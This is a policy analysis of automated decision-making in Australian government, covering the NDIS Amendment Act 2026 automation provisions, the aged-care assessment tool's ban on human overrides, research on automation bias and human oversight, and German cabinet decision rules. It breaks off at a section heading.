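Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) told a Senate committee in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment* that federal Acts contained 46 provisions of this kind by 2024. Parliament had added them one at a time, with inconsistent safeguards and in many cases none. All three work at the Human Technology Institute in Sydney, and Edward Santow is a former human rights commissioner.

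### Does a decision need a mind?

Without a deeming provision, it is unclear whether a computer's output is a decision. The leading Australian case is *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). Pintarich owed a large tax bill plus interest. In December 2014 a tax officer typed some details into a template system, which generated a letter offering to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, including the interest. The officer did not check the letter before it went out. Pintarich paid, and the tax office later told him he still owed the interest because nobody had decided to waive it.

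The Full Court of the Federal Court agreed with the tax office by two judges to one. In the majority's view, a decision requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process and an outward act that expresses that conclusion. The letter was an outward act, but the officer had never concluded that the tax office should waive the interest, so there was no decision.

Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the legal idea of a decision had to keep up with automated systems, which increasingly produce outcomes without any human mental process. He also thought it would undermine administrative law if an authority could send someone what looked like a decision and later disown it because of what had gone on in an official's head, which the recipient has no way of knowing.

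The majority's rule makes some sense where a machine garbles what an official meant, but it works badly for a fully automated system, in which no official thinks about the individual case. An agency could then disown a favourable result, and someone the system refused might have no "decision" to challenge. Kerr's approach avoids both problems. Parliament can also avoid them by deeming a person to have made the decision.

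### Section 59B: what a program may do

The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for support such as therapy, equipment and home care for people with a permanent and significant disability. It spends more than A$50 billion a year. Each participant has a plan with a budget, and participants or their providers claim money from it. The chief executive of the agency that runs the scheme holds the main decision-making powers and delegates many of them to staff. The decisions are therefore not strictly ministerial, but the minister, Mark Butler, controls how far automation can spread and answers to parliament for the scheme.

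According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Introduction into parliament*, the government introduced the bill on 14 May 2026 and it became law on 20 August. The law's full name is the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act 2026, Act 66 of that year. The House of Representatives amended the automation provisions in July. The Senate made many other changes in August, but the department's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) lists none that affect automation.

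Section 59B lets the chief executive arrange, in writing, for computer programs to take "administrative action" under the chief executive's oversight. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) explains this includes making or refusing to make a decision, making part of one, using a power, carrying out a duty, and related steps such as sending a notice. A program can therefore decide a claim alone, or do one step and leave the rest to an official.

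The action may involve an "evaluative determination", the Act's term for exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgment or forming a state of mind. Brennan and colleagues call this the most radical part of the automation provisions and say that, to their knowledge, no Australian law had explicitly allowed it before.

The strange-sounding reference to states of mind probably applies mostly to routine checks. Before the agency pays a claim, the chief executive must be "satisfied" that someone entitled to claim made it in time and on the right form. Being satisfied is a state of mind, so even comparing two dates counts as an evaluative determination. After *Pintarich*, an agency that let a program do this without clear permission would have been taking a risk, so part of what looks radical in section 59B only removes doubt about whether programs can do routine checks.

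The law treats anything a program does under such an arrangement as the chief executive's own act "for all purposes", so the agency could not disown the result as the tax office did in *Pintarich*. But the rule might not have covered the letter in that case. According to a note to section 59B, a program needs no arrangement if it only helps an official, for instance by recommending a figure or sending a notice. Without an arrangement, the law does not treat the program's act as the chief executive's. If an official's template produced a letter that promised too much, the agency could still try to argue that nobody had made a decision.

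### Section 59C: four provisions now, and perhaps others later

The Act lists four provisions that the chief executive may automate. Three of them, sections 45, 45A and 45C, concern payments, claims and maximum prices. The government justifies including these three mainly by the volume of claims. The agency processes about 660,000 a day, many already with the help of computers, and the government says the agency could not handle that many by hand. The government also wanted express legal authority for what the programs do.

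The fourth is section 33, which governs what goes into a participant's existing type of plan, including the funding. The government says it listed the section so that programs could sort supports into standard groups and treat participants more consistently. However, the list includes all of section 33, so a later chief executive could try to automate more than the sorting without asking parliament or the minister.

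The minister can also add any other provision of the NDIS Act, or of the rules under it, to the list by legislative instrument. If the provision involves evaluative determinations, the minister must first be satisfied that adding it is "appropriate". The department is already considering checks on whether applicants meet the age and residence requirements. It left out the sections on a new planning system because it had not yet worked out what a computer should do there.

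Brennan and colleagues object that legislation "cannot be a blank cheque". They point out that the minister could, in theory, use this power to automate the whole scheme. They also argue that whether automation is appropriate depends largely on whether the system works, so a government that cannot yet show this should not have the power. The government sees the same uncertainty as a reason to have it. It listed only the provisions it was confident about, and the minister can add others once the work is done.

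Either house of parliament can disallow the minister's instrument, which is a real check because the government does not control the Senate. Senators from several parties have already passed a bill against an aged-care tool that staff could not override, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. But disallowance is only a veto, so parliament cannot use it to add a safeguard. A senator who would accept automated residence checks only if an official confirmed every refusal would have to negotiate with the minister or vote the whole instrument down. A firmer test than "appropriate" would have helped, because the word is so vague that a court would rarely find it irrational for a minister to be satisfied that the test was met.

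### Section 59D: discretion as a decision tree

A program may not make an evaluative determination until the chief executive has made a "standard operating procedure instrument" for it. This document lists circumstances and specifies how the determination must "always" be made if they exist, or if they do not. The chief executive must be satisfied that the procedure is consistent with how a chief executive may decide, and that each circumstance is objective enough for a program to ascertain. A case that fits none of the circumstances goes to a person.

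The government gives the example of claims for simple equipment. If an item costs less than a set amount, appears on a pre-approved list and fits the participant's plan, the computer program approves it. Otherwise, an official looks at the claim.

So the chief executive exercises the discretion in advance for a whole class of cases, and the program applies the result. For the circumstances the procedure covers, parliament has lifted the ban Miller described on replacing a discretion with a fixed rule. A participant could hardly complain that the chief executive had fettered the discretion by deciding how it must "always" be exercised, because the statute requires that decision, but could still complain that the procedure conflicted with the rest of the Act.

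The 2026 Act is narrower than the older provisions in that it requires a published decision tree. Neither section 495A of the Migration Act nor the British law on benefits has this requirement. Under section 59D, the agency could not use a language model to read a person's file and decide how much help they need, because nobody would have set the answer beforehand.

A model might still be used to establish whether a circumstance exists. Suppose the procedure approves a bath rail whenever an occupational therapist has recommended one. A model can read the therapist's letter and find the recommendation, which older software could not do reliably. The test depends partly on what a program can ascertain, so the Act may permit more automation as models improve, without being amended. But the word "objective" should exclude a circumstance such as "the family is coping badly", however often a model's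 answer matched an expert's.

Brennan and colleagues think the Act itself should say that discretion, evaluative judgment and states of mind generally should not be automated, except where automation clearly benefits the person. Disability needs vary enormously, and discretion exists largely for people who do not fit the usual categories. Under the current law, the limits on each computer program will instead be in a procedure that the chief executive writes and parliament cannot veto.

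Their exception for beneficial decisions is attractive because wrongly approving a shower chair loses the scheme only the price of the chair, while wrongly refusing one may leave someone unable to wash. But their proposed wording generally requires a person to form any state of mind the law calls for. A person would therefore generally have to reject every duplicate claim and every claim that exceeds a participant's budget, because the chief executive must be "satisfied" about these too. With 660,000 claims a day, this would absorb staff whom the agency needs for harder cases. A better version would let programs refuse claims on plain facts and keep people for refusals that require judgment.

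### A correction that only one person can make

The chief executive may replace a program's action with a new decision if satisfied that the action was not "correct or preferable", for example because the program relied on incomplete data. The new decision can take effect from the day of the original one, so that someone whom the program wrongly refused is treated as if they had never been refused.

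The Migration Act lets the immigration minister replace certain computer decisions only with ones more favourable to the applicant. The disability law has no such limit, so in principle the chief executive could replace an approval with a refusal, and backdate it, after the participant had spent the money.

The chief executive may not delegate this power or any other power over automation. These are the chief executive's only powers with an express ban on delegation. The government's reason is that one named person at the top will be accountable for the legal and ethical effects of automation.

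Brennan and colleagues see a bottleneck in correcting a program's mistakes. Staff who notice a mistake apparently cannot correct it themselves, and the chief executive does not have to consider a request for correction, so a participant approaches as a "supplicant". If programs handled every claim and got only one in 1,000 wrong, they would make 660 mistakes a day, and only the chief executive could replace those decisions. Staff could prepare the corrections in a batch for the chief executive to sign, but Australian cases about decision-makers who signed papers they had no time to read suggest that this could cause trouble too.

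The government's reason is a good one for having the chief executive decide whether to automate, since a chief executive who must personally approve a system is likely to ask harder questions about it than a manager three levels down. But it does little to support concentrating corrections with the chief executive too. The official who has an invoice on screen is best placed to see that a program misread it, and the chief executive would remain just as responsible for the program if that official could fix the error.

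The agency can limit the damage by keeping difficult claims away from the program, because an arrangement to use a program does not stop the chief executive from deciding a case directly. Some participants can also ask for a review, which does not depend on the chief executive's power to substitute a new decision for the program's. For everyone else, the chief executive's correction may be the only remedy short of going to court.

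### One late claim and its legal authors

Leila, an invented participant, has a plan that includes physiotherapy for a spinal injury. She pays for a session on 1 February 2027 and then spends two months in hospital with an infection. She claims the money on 12 May, 100 days after the session. The time limit for claims has been 90 days since 1 December 2026, but the agency can accept a later claim if there were exceptional circumstances and the participant claimed within a reasonable time.

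| Step | Who acts in fact | Who is the author in law |
|---|---|---|
| The agency approves Leila's plan | An official | The official, as the chief executive's delegate |
| The agency sets the rules for automated claims | The chief executive, probably from a staff draft | The chief executive, who cannot delegate this |
| Leila's claim arrives late and the agency rejects it | A program | The chief executive |
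| Leila complains and the agency replaces the decision | The chief executive, probably on staff advice | The chief executive, who cannot delegate this |
| The agency reviews the decision, if the Act allows it | An official, or the chief executive | Whoever carries out the review |
| The tribunal reviews the decision, if the Act allows it | A tribunal member | The tribunal |

Law and fact differ most at the rejection. Legally, the chief executive made that decision, but the chief executive has never heard of Leila, and nobody has considered whether two months in hospital counts as exceptional.

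The program's rejection of the claim may have been unlawful. A program can check the 90-day limit objectively, as the government says, but deciding whether a case is "exceptional" requires judgment. A procedure that always rejected late claims would ignore part of the statute, and the chief executive could not properly be satisfied that it matched the way a person may decide. The sensible design is to ask late claimants for a reason and send those who give one to an official, who would then make the decision. If the agency left that question off the form, the program would reject the claims of Leila and everyone else who had a good excuse.

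Leila would next need to find out what happened. If the Act already requires the agency to notify her of the decision, section 59E requires the agency to state in the notice that a computer program made it. The section does not require the agency to explain how the program worked. Brennan and colleagues wanted every affected person to get the legal and factual basis of the decision, so that nobody would have to disprove a conclusion they could not understand, as people had to under the Robodebt scheme.

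Section 59E also obliges the chief executive to take "all reasonable steps", such as testing the system and getting legal advice on its rules, to ensure that a program only does what a person could lawfully do. But a decision is still valid if the chief executive fails to take these steps or the notice fails to mention the computer. The government argues that doubts about thousands of decisions a day could disrupt the payments participants depend on. This worry is fair, because an untested program would also have approved most of those payments.

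Under this law, Leila gains little by proving that nobody tested the program. Huq's argument about departments that rely on untested systems would be much less useful here than in Britain. She would do better to argue that the rejection itself was unlawful because nobody considered her reasons. She could also argue that the procedure did not meet section 59D, since the clauses that protect decisions from invalidity cover breaches of section 59E. The government accepts that people can still go to court.

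A merits review would suit her better than a court case, because the reviewer can decide the claim afresh. The Act keeps review rights the same as if a person had made the decision. Brennan and colleagues feared that internal review would become narrower in practice, because the law treats the chief executive as having made every automated decision, and people normally may not review their own decisions. Section 59B(6) largely resolves this problem by letting the chief executive review a program's decision. Another official could presumably review it too, since the ban on delegation applies to automation powers, not reviews.

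Their other, more serious worry about review concerns the new planning system, which the government intends to roll out from April 2027. An assessor will interview the participant using a tool called I-CAN. According to press reports that Brennan and colleagues cite, staff will be unable to amend the computer-generated funding plan and can only ask for another assessment. The department's consultation papers described the assessment as an input to the plan, not a reviewable decision. On Brennan and colleagues' reading, the Administrative Review Tribunal could then send a participant back for another assessment but could no longer change the plan itself. In 2024–25, 73% of NDIS cases at the tribunal ended with a changed decision.

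The agency promised in December 2025 that "Plans will always be approved by real people who are trained NDIS staff", according to Dubbo Photo News' *Dubbo mum petitions parliament as AI decision-making looms in NDIS*. That promise could be true and still be of little use to a participant if those staff can approve a figure but cannot override it.

### What the amendments fixed

The Senate committee raised concerns in an interim report on 23 June, and the House amended the bill on 1 July. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) says the main change to automation is a duty to publish details of certain arrangements on the agency's website at least seven days before they start. More precisely, the chief executive must publish a proposed standard operating procedure seven days before making it, and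 the final version goes on the public register of legislation.

This addresses part of the complaint about transparency. A disability organisation could read the draft rules for late claims, notice that they make no exception for people in hospital, and tell the agency before the program rejects anyone. But seven days is a short time to do this, and the chief executive has no duty to invite comments or reply to them. The rule also does not apply to tools that only assist an official, which Brennan and colleagues wanted the safeguards to cover.

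Parliament also required an independent review of the whole Act. The department's July fact sheet dates the review to 2029, while the memorandum puts its start in October 2027, alongside a review of an earlier law. The subjects the reviewers must examine include appeal rights and participants' outcomes, but not automation.

Brennan and colleagues had complained that every example in the original memorandum involved rejecting claims. The government responded by adding an example of automatic approvals for simple equipment to the revised memorandum, but the Act still lets computer programs refuse claims.

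In August the Senate added safeguards on debts. The agency must tell a participant that a debt exists and why, allow 28 days for a response, and explain any decision to recover the money. These rules apply whether or not a computer was involved. They would help someone if the chief executive reversed the approval of their claim and backdated the reversal. They also address the old fear of unexplained debts more directly than any of the automation provisions do.

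Parliament left most of the main criticisms unaddressed. It kept the minister's power to add provisions and the ban on delegating corrections. It did not reserve discretion for people or assign an outside body to check the procedures. It also did not adopt the complete ban on automated decisions that People with Disability Australia requested in *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). More than 4,500 people and organisations took part in the Senate inquiry, but the committee recommended only that the bill proceed, according to People with Disability Australia's *PWDA slams Senate Committee’s Recommendation to Pass NDIS Bill* (2026).

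Brennan and colleagues also wanted independent tests of each system and published error rates. Under the Act, which requires less, the agency's annual report must describe the kinds of automated action the chief executive found to be wrong and the kinds of corrections made, but need not give numbers. The report also covers only mistakes that reached the chief executive, so a report that lists few could mean that the programs work well or that very few complaints reached that office.

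### The framework for the whole government

Many of these arguments would matter less if Australia had general rules for automated decisions that the disability law could rely on. The royal commission on Robodebt recommended in 2023 that the government consider legislating such rules. The Attorney-General's Department consulted on them in late 2024 but had published no report or recommendations by the end of May 2026.

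In mid-2026 the government assigned the Attorney-General to develop a framework for regulating automated decisions in federal agencies, as one of five AI safety priorities, iTnews reported. The government said the framework's purpose was "ensuring fair, accurate and transparent government decision-making". The government had not produced a law by 7 September, when the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026*. The bill proposes one standard for the whole government, including human oversight and override for high-risk decisions and a fast right to review.

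In The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*, Chaney says that automation can handle routine decisions faster and more consistently than people alone, and free public servants for complex cases. Her bill would also create a public register of automated systems under the Commonwealth Ombudsman.

There is a good case for the register. In October 2025 the Information Commissioner's office checked the websites of 23 agencies that the law allows to automate decisions. Mondaq's *Automated decision‑making and public reporting* reports that four of them (17%) disclosed in the relevant part of their websites that they automated decisions. Another 39% mentioned automated decisions without confirming that they used them, and none had published a policy on them. The office selected the agencies for their legal authority, and the public cannot tell whether most of them use it. Some press coverage has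 misreported the review as finding that all 23 use automated decisions.

Chaney's bill needs government votes to pass the House of Representatives. Until either her version or the Attorney-General's becomes law, the rules on who may correct a computer's decision will differ between the Acts that allow such decisions, and some of those Acts have no rules on this at all.

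## Australia's aged-care assessment tool: what happens when staff cannot override

Under Australia's disability law, only the agency's chief executive can replace a computer's decision. The country's home-care program for older people is stricter. Since November 2025, assessors have had to accept the computer's result even when they think it sets someone's funding too low, and so have the people who formally approve it. In October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against federal agencies, called for a change in the law. But a power to override helps only if people use it well, and research on whether they do is mixed.

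### From an interview to a funding level

Support at Home pays for services such as cleaning, meals and gardening so that older people can stay out of nursing homes. An assessor interviews the applicant and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool, a national digital questionnaire. It includes 11 clinically validated tests, and the assessor uses the ones that seem relevant. An algorithm then calculates a funding level in three stages, according to papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom-of-information law:

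1. It establishes what the person can do unaided.
2. It assesses how well the person's needs are being met now.
3. It adjusts for "compounding factors", which make one person's situation more complicated than that of others with similar abilities and help.

The eight funding levels are worth between A$10,731 and A$78,106 a year. Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening* puts the loss for someone placed one level too low at A$5,300 to A$20,000 a year. A second algorithm determines how urgently the person needs help, and so how long they wait.

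The department says the process is not AI and only follows published rules (HelloCare, 2025). That is mostly fair, but the third stage uses regression equations (formulas fitted to data), and the department acknowledged in an October 2025 email that the rules did not contain them.

Suppose an applicant named Joan is 84 and cannot bathe alone. Her husband helps her every morning, so the assessor records that she has help. During the interview he asks the same question four times and leaves the stove on. The assessor can see that his help won't last, but if the questionnaire has nowhere to record this, Joan gets the same level of support as a woman whose husband is well.

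In law, a person called an "assessment delegate" still approves the services and sets the level. But the department reads section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025 as fixing the criteria so tightly that the delegate cannot choose a different level for ongoing home support. On that reading, the aged-care rules differ from the disability law, which allows discretion and lets a computer exercise it.

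The software still has an override function. Assessors may use it to recommend a nursing home or a short-term program such as end-of-life care, but the department told them not to use it to move someone between levels, for example from level 3 to level 4. Joan's assessor therefore has the information and the means to correct her result, but no legal authority to do so.

### When the result became binding

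Accounts of the tool give two starting dates. The department planned to begin using it for the older home-care programs in July 2024, and assessors lost the power to change its result in November 2025.

The department tried the questionnaire for three months from April 2023 and collected 22,002 assessments. Assessors completed more than 200,000 in the financial year that began in July 2024. Official guidance from May 2025 still let them accept or adjust the result. The result became binding on 1 November 2025, when Support at Home and a new Aged Care Act took effect. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports evidence to a Senate inquiry that the government had decided to remove the override before the 2024–25 budget. That budget came out in May 2024, before the tool was in regular use.

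Taylor Fry, a consultancy that reviewed the 2023 trial data for the department, had advised that it would be prudent to run such a system for a while without letting it determine funding. Its review did not cover whether the tool could perform well enough to replace a human decision-maker.

The department had 16 months of experience before it removed the override, but staff had not tried the version of the tool they then had to follow. The department had changed the algorithm in response to that experience, and the Ombudsman found that its trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026).

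### Complaints, an investigation and a bill

By late March 2026, about 800 people had formally asked for a review of their assessment, according to Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*. That is roughly one request for every 100 assessments, if assessors were working at the previous year's pace. The rate is hard to interpret because people have only 28 days to ask and many don't know how the tool reached its result, so a wrong level may well go unchallenged. The Nationals, an opposition party, later reported a nearly six-fold rise in review requests in a year in *Coalition puts the care back into aged care*. The Older Persons Advocacy Network, which helps people deal with the system, reported a 50% rise in requests for information and advocacy.

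The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, announced an investigation in April and, in a report published on 26 October, found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* quotes his view that a reasonable person would "lack confidence that the system is in fact fair and consistent". SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* describes one complaint, from the family of a woman with a progressive neurological disease who faced a wait of 10 to 11 months despite considerable needs.

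The Ombudsman's investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically right or establish how often they were wrong. Ageing Australia, an industry body, has more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes, but a set of complaints can't be used to calculate an error rate, and care providers benefit when their clients get more funding. His findings about law, transparency and supervision don't depend on an error rate.

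On 2 July the Senate passed a bill to restore the override, with only the governing Labor Party against. That morning the aged care minister, Sam Rae, promised a different route, in which a delegate could refer a difficult case to the head of the department, who could then exercise discretion (Egan, 2026, *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*). Three proposals are now under consideration.

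| Proposal | Who could change the result | When | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate bill | The assessor | The tool has understated the person's needs or priority | Passed the Senate, but was not law by late October |
| Ombudsman's recommendation | The assessment delegate | The result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests | The department "noted" it |
| Government's route | The head of the department, on referral | Exceptional circumstances | Due to start in January 2027 |

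The bill would also require notices to explain how the tool was used, and would let people assessed since November 2025 seek a new assessment, according to HelloCare (2026). In late November, a Senate committee again urged the government to let clinicians override the algorithms (Cedar News, *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed*, 2026). The government has promised an independent review of both algorithms in the first half of 2027.

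### Does consistency justify the ban?

The department's main reason for barring overrides is consistency. In its talking points for assessors' employers, it says the method ensures that "people with similar characteristics and functional needs receive the same level of funding". This is a respectable aim, because if one assessor is generous and another strict, Joan's funding depends on which one assesses her. Rae has also said that the previous system misallocated A$4 billion.

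The algorithm always gives the same level for the same answers, but two assessors may record different answers for the same person. One may write that Joan's husband meets her need for help with bathing, and another that he meets it only partly. Egan's *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm* (2026) reports that Rae told parliament in February that the algorithm first "relies on assessors documenting their advice". The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* complains that the department blamed the assessors' input when results turned out badly. If assessors' judgments vary too much to be trusted at the last step, they must also vary when assessors record the answers. The department could reduce that variation by training and checking its assessors, but it had not verified that all of them held the required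 clinical qualifications, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*.

Banning overrides may also lead assessors to hide their judgment in the answers they enter. Since June 2026, a delegate who spots an error has been able to send an assessment back to the assessor for correction, but staff can change only what goes into the system, as HelloCare (2026) points out. An assessor who is sure that Joan needs level 5 will be tempted to learn which answers produce it. There is no evidence of how often this happens, but it would be worse than an open override because the file would contain a false answer instead of a reason for the override. False answers would also corrupt the data that the department uses to improve the algorithm.

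The algorithm's designers relied on experts' estimates of the support that each set of questionnaire answers called for. They did not follow people to see which services those people needed and how they fared. The tool therefore approximates what experts would conclude from a questionnaire, but an expert who has met the person cannot override its result.

The department could test its argument fairly cheaply. It could send two assessors separately to each of 500 people, then compare the answers they record and the levels they would choose. It could also study the adjustments assessors made before November 2025. The ban on overrides added little consistency if assessors changed one result in 50, for reasons their colleagues accepted, but the department has a much better case if they changed a third, almost always upwards.

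Cost is probably a stronger argument for the ban on overrides than consistency. Rae said that the Senate bill would cost A$6–11 billion and lengthen waits by about five months, figures that Egan calls unsubstantiated. Higher costs and longer waits are still plausible, because the bill lets assessors correct results that are too low but not ones that are too high, and an assessor facing a worried family would have good reason to approve more help. More than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help in June 2026, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*, so moving Joan up the queue would make someone else wait longer. Letting assessors adjust results in both directions, with a second signature for large increases, would address much of this concern.

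### Do people use an override well?

Most research on this predates language models and concerns tools that produced only a score or a prediction. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, two on citizens (605 and 904 people) and one on 1,345 civil servants. Participants made staffing decisions for an imaginary school. They received advice from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other evidence that contradicted it. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. In the second experiment, citizens were more likely to follow advice that matched an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. Civil servants did not show this pattern, perhaps because the Dutch childcare benefits scandal had recently made them wary.

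This is mildly reassuring, but it shows only that people did not defer to a machine more than to an expert. They may still have been bad at noticing when either was wrong. The participants also had no other files waiting.

Field evidence comes from a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide whether to send an investigator. A tool shows them a risk score from 1 to 20. For a time, a technical fault caused it to show some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the workers' decisions with the scores the tool should have shown. The workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) found that, over four years at the same hotline, following the algorithm alone would have produced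 a 20% gap between the rates at which Black and white children were investigated, which the workers reduced to 9%. Human judgment made treatment more equal in this case, the opposite of what Australia's department fears, though a smaller gap does not prove that the individual decisions were better.

The best recent experiment with a language model is more worrying. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases and advice from GPT-4o. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. These doctors scored about 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others. They were free to ignore the advice but often followed it. GPT-4o is now an old model, but because the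 researchers planted the errors, a better model would not obviously change the result. It might make things worse, since people check less when mistakes are rare.

The call workers and the doctors probably differed in what they knew. A call worker heard the caller's story, which was not part of the score, while the doctors read the same page as the model and had only their own reasoning to weigh against its fluent argument. Joan's assessor is much more like the call worker.

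People can also override a result that was right. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to improve performance when the people were better than the AI, and to worsen it when the AI was better. On this evidence, assessors should not second-guess the tool's arithmetic, but they should be able to act on factors it does not measure.

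Ben Green (2022) reaches a harsher conclusion in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He reviewed 41 policies and found that they generally ask people to do things the evidence suggests they cannot, such as reliably spotting a bad output. He also thinks these policies shield faulty tools from criticism, because the agency can point to the human. He would require agencies to show that their proposed oversight works before they use a tool, and to submit that evidence for public approval. His criticism also applies to the Senate bill. If it became law and assessors rarely overrode the tool, ministers could say that a clinician had agreed to every result, and there would be less pressure to fix the algorithm.

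### What a working override needs

The first requirement is that somebody who knows the case has the authority to override the tool. The Ombudsman's proposal gives that authority to the delegate, and the Senate bill gives it to the assessor. The government's route gives it to the head of a large department, which risks the same bottleneck as the disability law's rule on corrections. The head will learn about Joan's husband only if two people, one after the other, think the information is worth passing on. UA.News reports that the Ombudsman doubted this route would be enough.

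An override also takes time. Joan's assessor has already done the interview, so writing up an override might take her another ten minutes. Someone who hasn't met Joan would take much longer to make the same decision and would be more likely to get it wrong. But if the assessor's employer expects six assessments a day and counts only finished ones, even ten extra minutes makes the target harder to meet, and she will learn to let small errors go.

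The person must also know something that the tool did not take into account, and have a chance to think about it before the result appears. The department could ask assessors to write down the level they expect before the software shows its own, which would make it harder for them to talk themselves into the software's answer. If a system consults a person only when its models disagree, that person cannot use such knowledge in cases where the models agree and are wrong.

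Staff must not be penalised for overriding the tool. In talking points from late 2025, the department promised to monitor overrides regularly as part of "contract management activities". It also promised a "supportive and educational" approach, and the monitoring was then meant to catch overrides that the department considered unlawful. Even so, a company whose contract is up for renewal will notice that the department is tracking overrides. If parliament restores the override and the monitoring continues unchanged, managers may discourage its use without being told to. Staff also need protection from families, who will press them to override.

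Finally, somebody has to record how often staff override the tool, in which direction, for what reasons, and what happens on review. The rate alone is ambiguous. If assessors change one result in 1,000, the tool may be excellent, or assessors may be failing to override it when it is wrong. The department could find out which by adding deliberately wrong results to the assessors' work, as Qazi and Ali did with the doctors, and counting how many they catch. It would have to correct the rest before they reached anyone. Publishing the figures would also help Rae's critics and defenders settle what an override costs.

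### If the tool has to stop

An override corrects only one result at a time, and the tool produces almost 4,000 a week, or 200,000 a year. The department would therefore need a fallback if a court found the algorithm unlawful or an update corrupted it. Such a need is plausible, given that Healthed urged the government to pause the algorithm until the Ombudsman had finished. A pause from April to October would have affected about 100,000 assessments.

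The fallback would need a legal basis. If the department reads its rules correctly, nobody may give Joan an ongoing level other than the one the tool produces, so it is unclear what a delegate could lawfully do without the tool. Staff could work through the first two stages on paper, because the rules set them out, but they would need the equations for the third. The department published information about the algorithm on 6 October 2026, but the Ombudsman was not sure that outside experts could use it to reproduce a result, and an assessor working on paper would do no better. If the algorithm itself were at fault, calculating by hand would reproduce its errors. The government would then need a standby rule, written in advance, that let assessors set a level by judgment and told them what to consider.

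An override would also need assessors who can still turn an interview into a funding level. Assessors still interview applicants, but they no longer practise setting the level, and those who joined after November 2025 may never have done it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied a comparable loss of skill at four Polish centres where doctors had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations *without* AI, the share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so other changes may explain part of the fall. Those doctors still did the whole procedure themselves, so an assessor who never sets a level could lose that ability faster.

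The assessors work for outside organisations, to which the department awarded five-year contracts worth A$1.5 billion in December 2024, according to ANAO's *Aged care single assessment system*. These organisations have no reason to maintain their assessors' skill in setting the level themselves if nobody pays them to use it, so the contracts would have to require it. For example, assessors could set the level without seeing the tool's answer in one case in 20, which would give them 10,000 practice cases a year. If two assessors did each of these cases independently, the department would also learn how consistent assessors are.

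A real stoppage would require extra staff, about 100 more full-time assessors nationally if setting a level by hand added an hour to each assessment. The department could manage this if it knew in advance who they would be. People already receiving care could keep their current level in the meantime. Staff could start with the most urgent new applicants, but they would also have to judge urgency by hand, because the second algorithm normally does that.

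## Germany and New Zealand: breaking deadlock in a coalition cabinet

An aged-care assessor with an override would have the last word on one person's funding. In a coalition cabinet, where two or more parties share the ministries, it is often unclear who has the last word, because a party that loses too often can leave and bring the government down. Coalitions have several ways to settle or tolerate disputes, and all of them rely on people. A model could help with some of this work, but it is much harder to see how it could make the final choice.

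### Germany: guidelines, votes and vetoes

Article 65 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, divides decisions between the chancellor, individual ministers and the cabinet. The chancellor determines "the general guidelines of policy" and is responsible for them (official translation, Federal Ministry of Justice, *The Federal Government*). Within these guidelines, ministers run their departments independently and on their own responsibility. The cabinet settles disagreements between ministers. For example, a chancellor could make flood protection a priority, the environment minister could choose which rivers to tackle first, and the cabinet would settle a dispute with the finance minister over the cost.

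The German parliament's research service explains how the cabinet breaks a tie in *Verfahren bei Entscheidungen der Bundesregierung und des Bundessicherheitsrats* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2022). Under its rules of procedure, the cabinet decides by majority, and the chair's vote decides a tie. The chair is normally the chancellor, so if 16 people split eight to eight, the chancellor's side wins. The finance minister can also force a second vote by objecting on matters of financial importance, and the justice and interior ministers can do so by objecting on legal grounds. The proposal then fails unless the chancellor and a majority of all ministers vote for it.

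In practice, German cabinets have mostly decided by consensus. When the Social Democrats, Greens and Free Democrats formed a government in 2021, they agreed that the cabinet would never outvote a coalition partner. The chancellor still had a casting vote under the rules, but could not use it against a partner without breaking the agreement. This in effect gave each party a veto, which protected the smaller parties but made deadlock more likely.

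Germany's Constitutional Court has also limited what counts as a cabinet decision. In 1994 it held that, for the government to issue a regulation, all cabinet members must know about the proposal and have a chance to take part, enough of them must take part, and a majority of those must agree. If ministers decide in writing between meetings, silence does not count as consent. A cabinet that let a model's draft regulation take effect unless somebody objected within two days would almost certainly break this rule.

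### The chancellor's letter of October 2022

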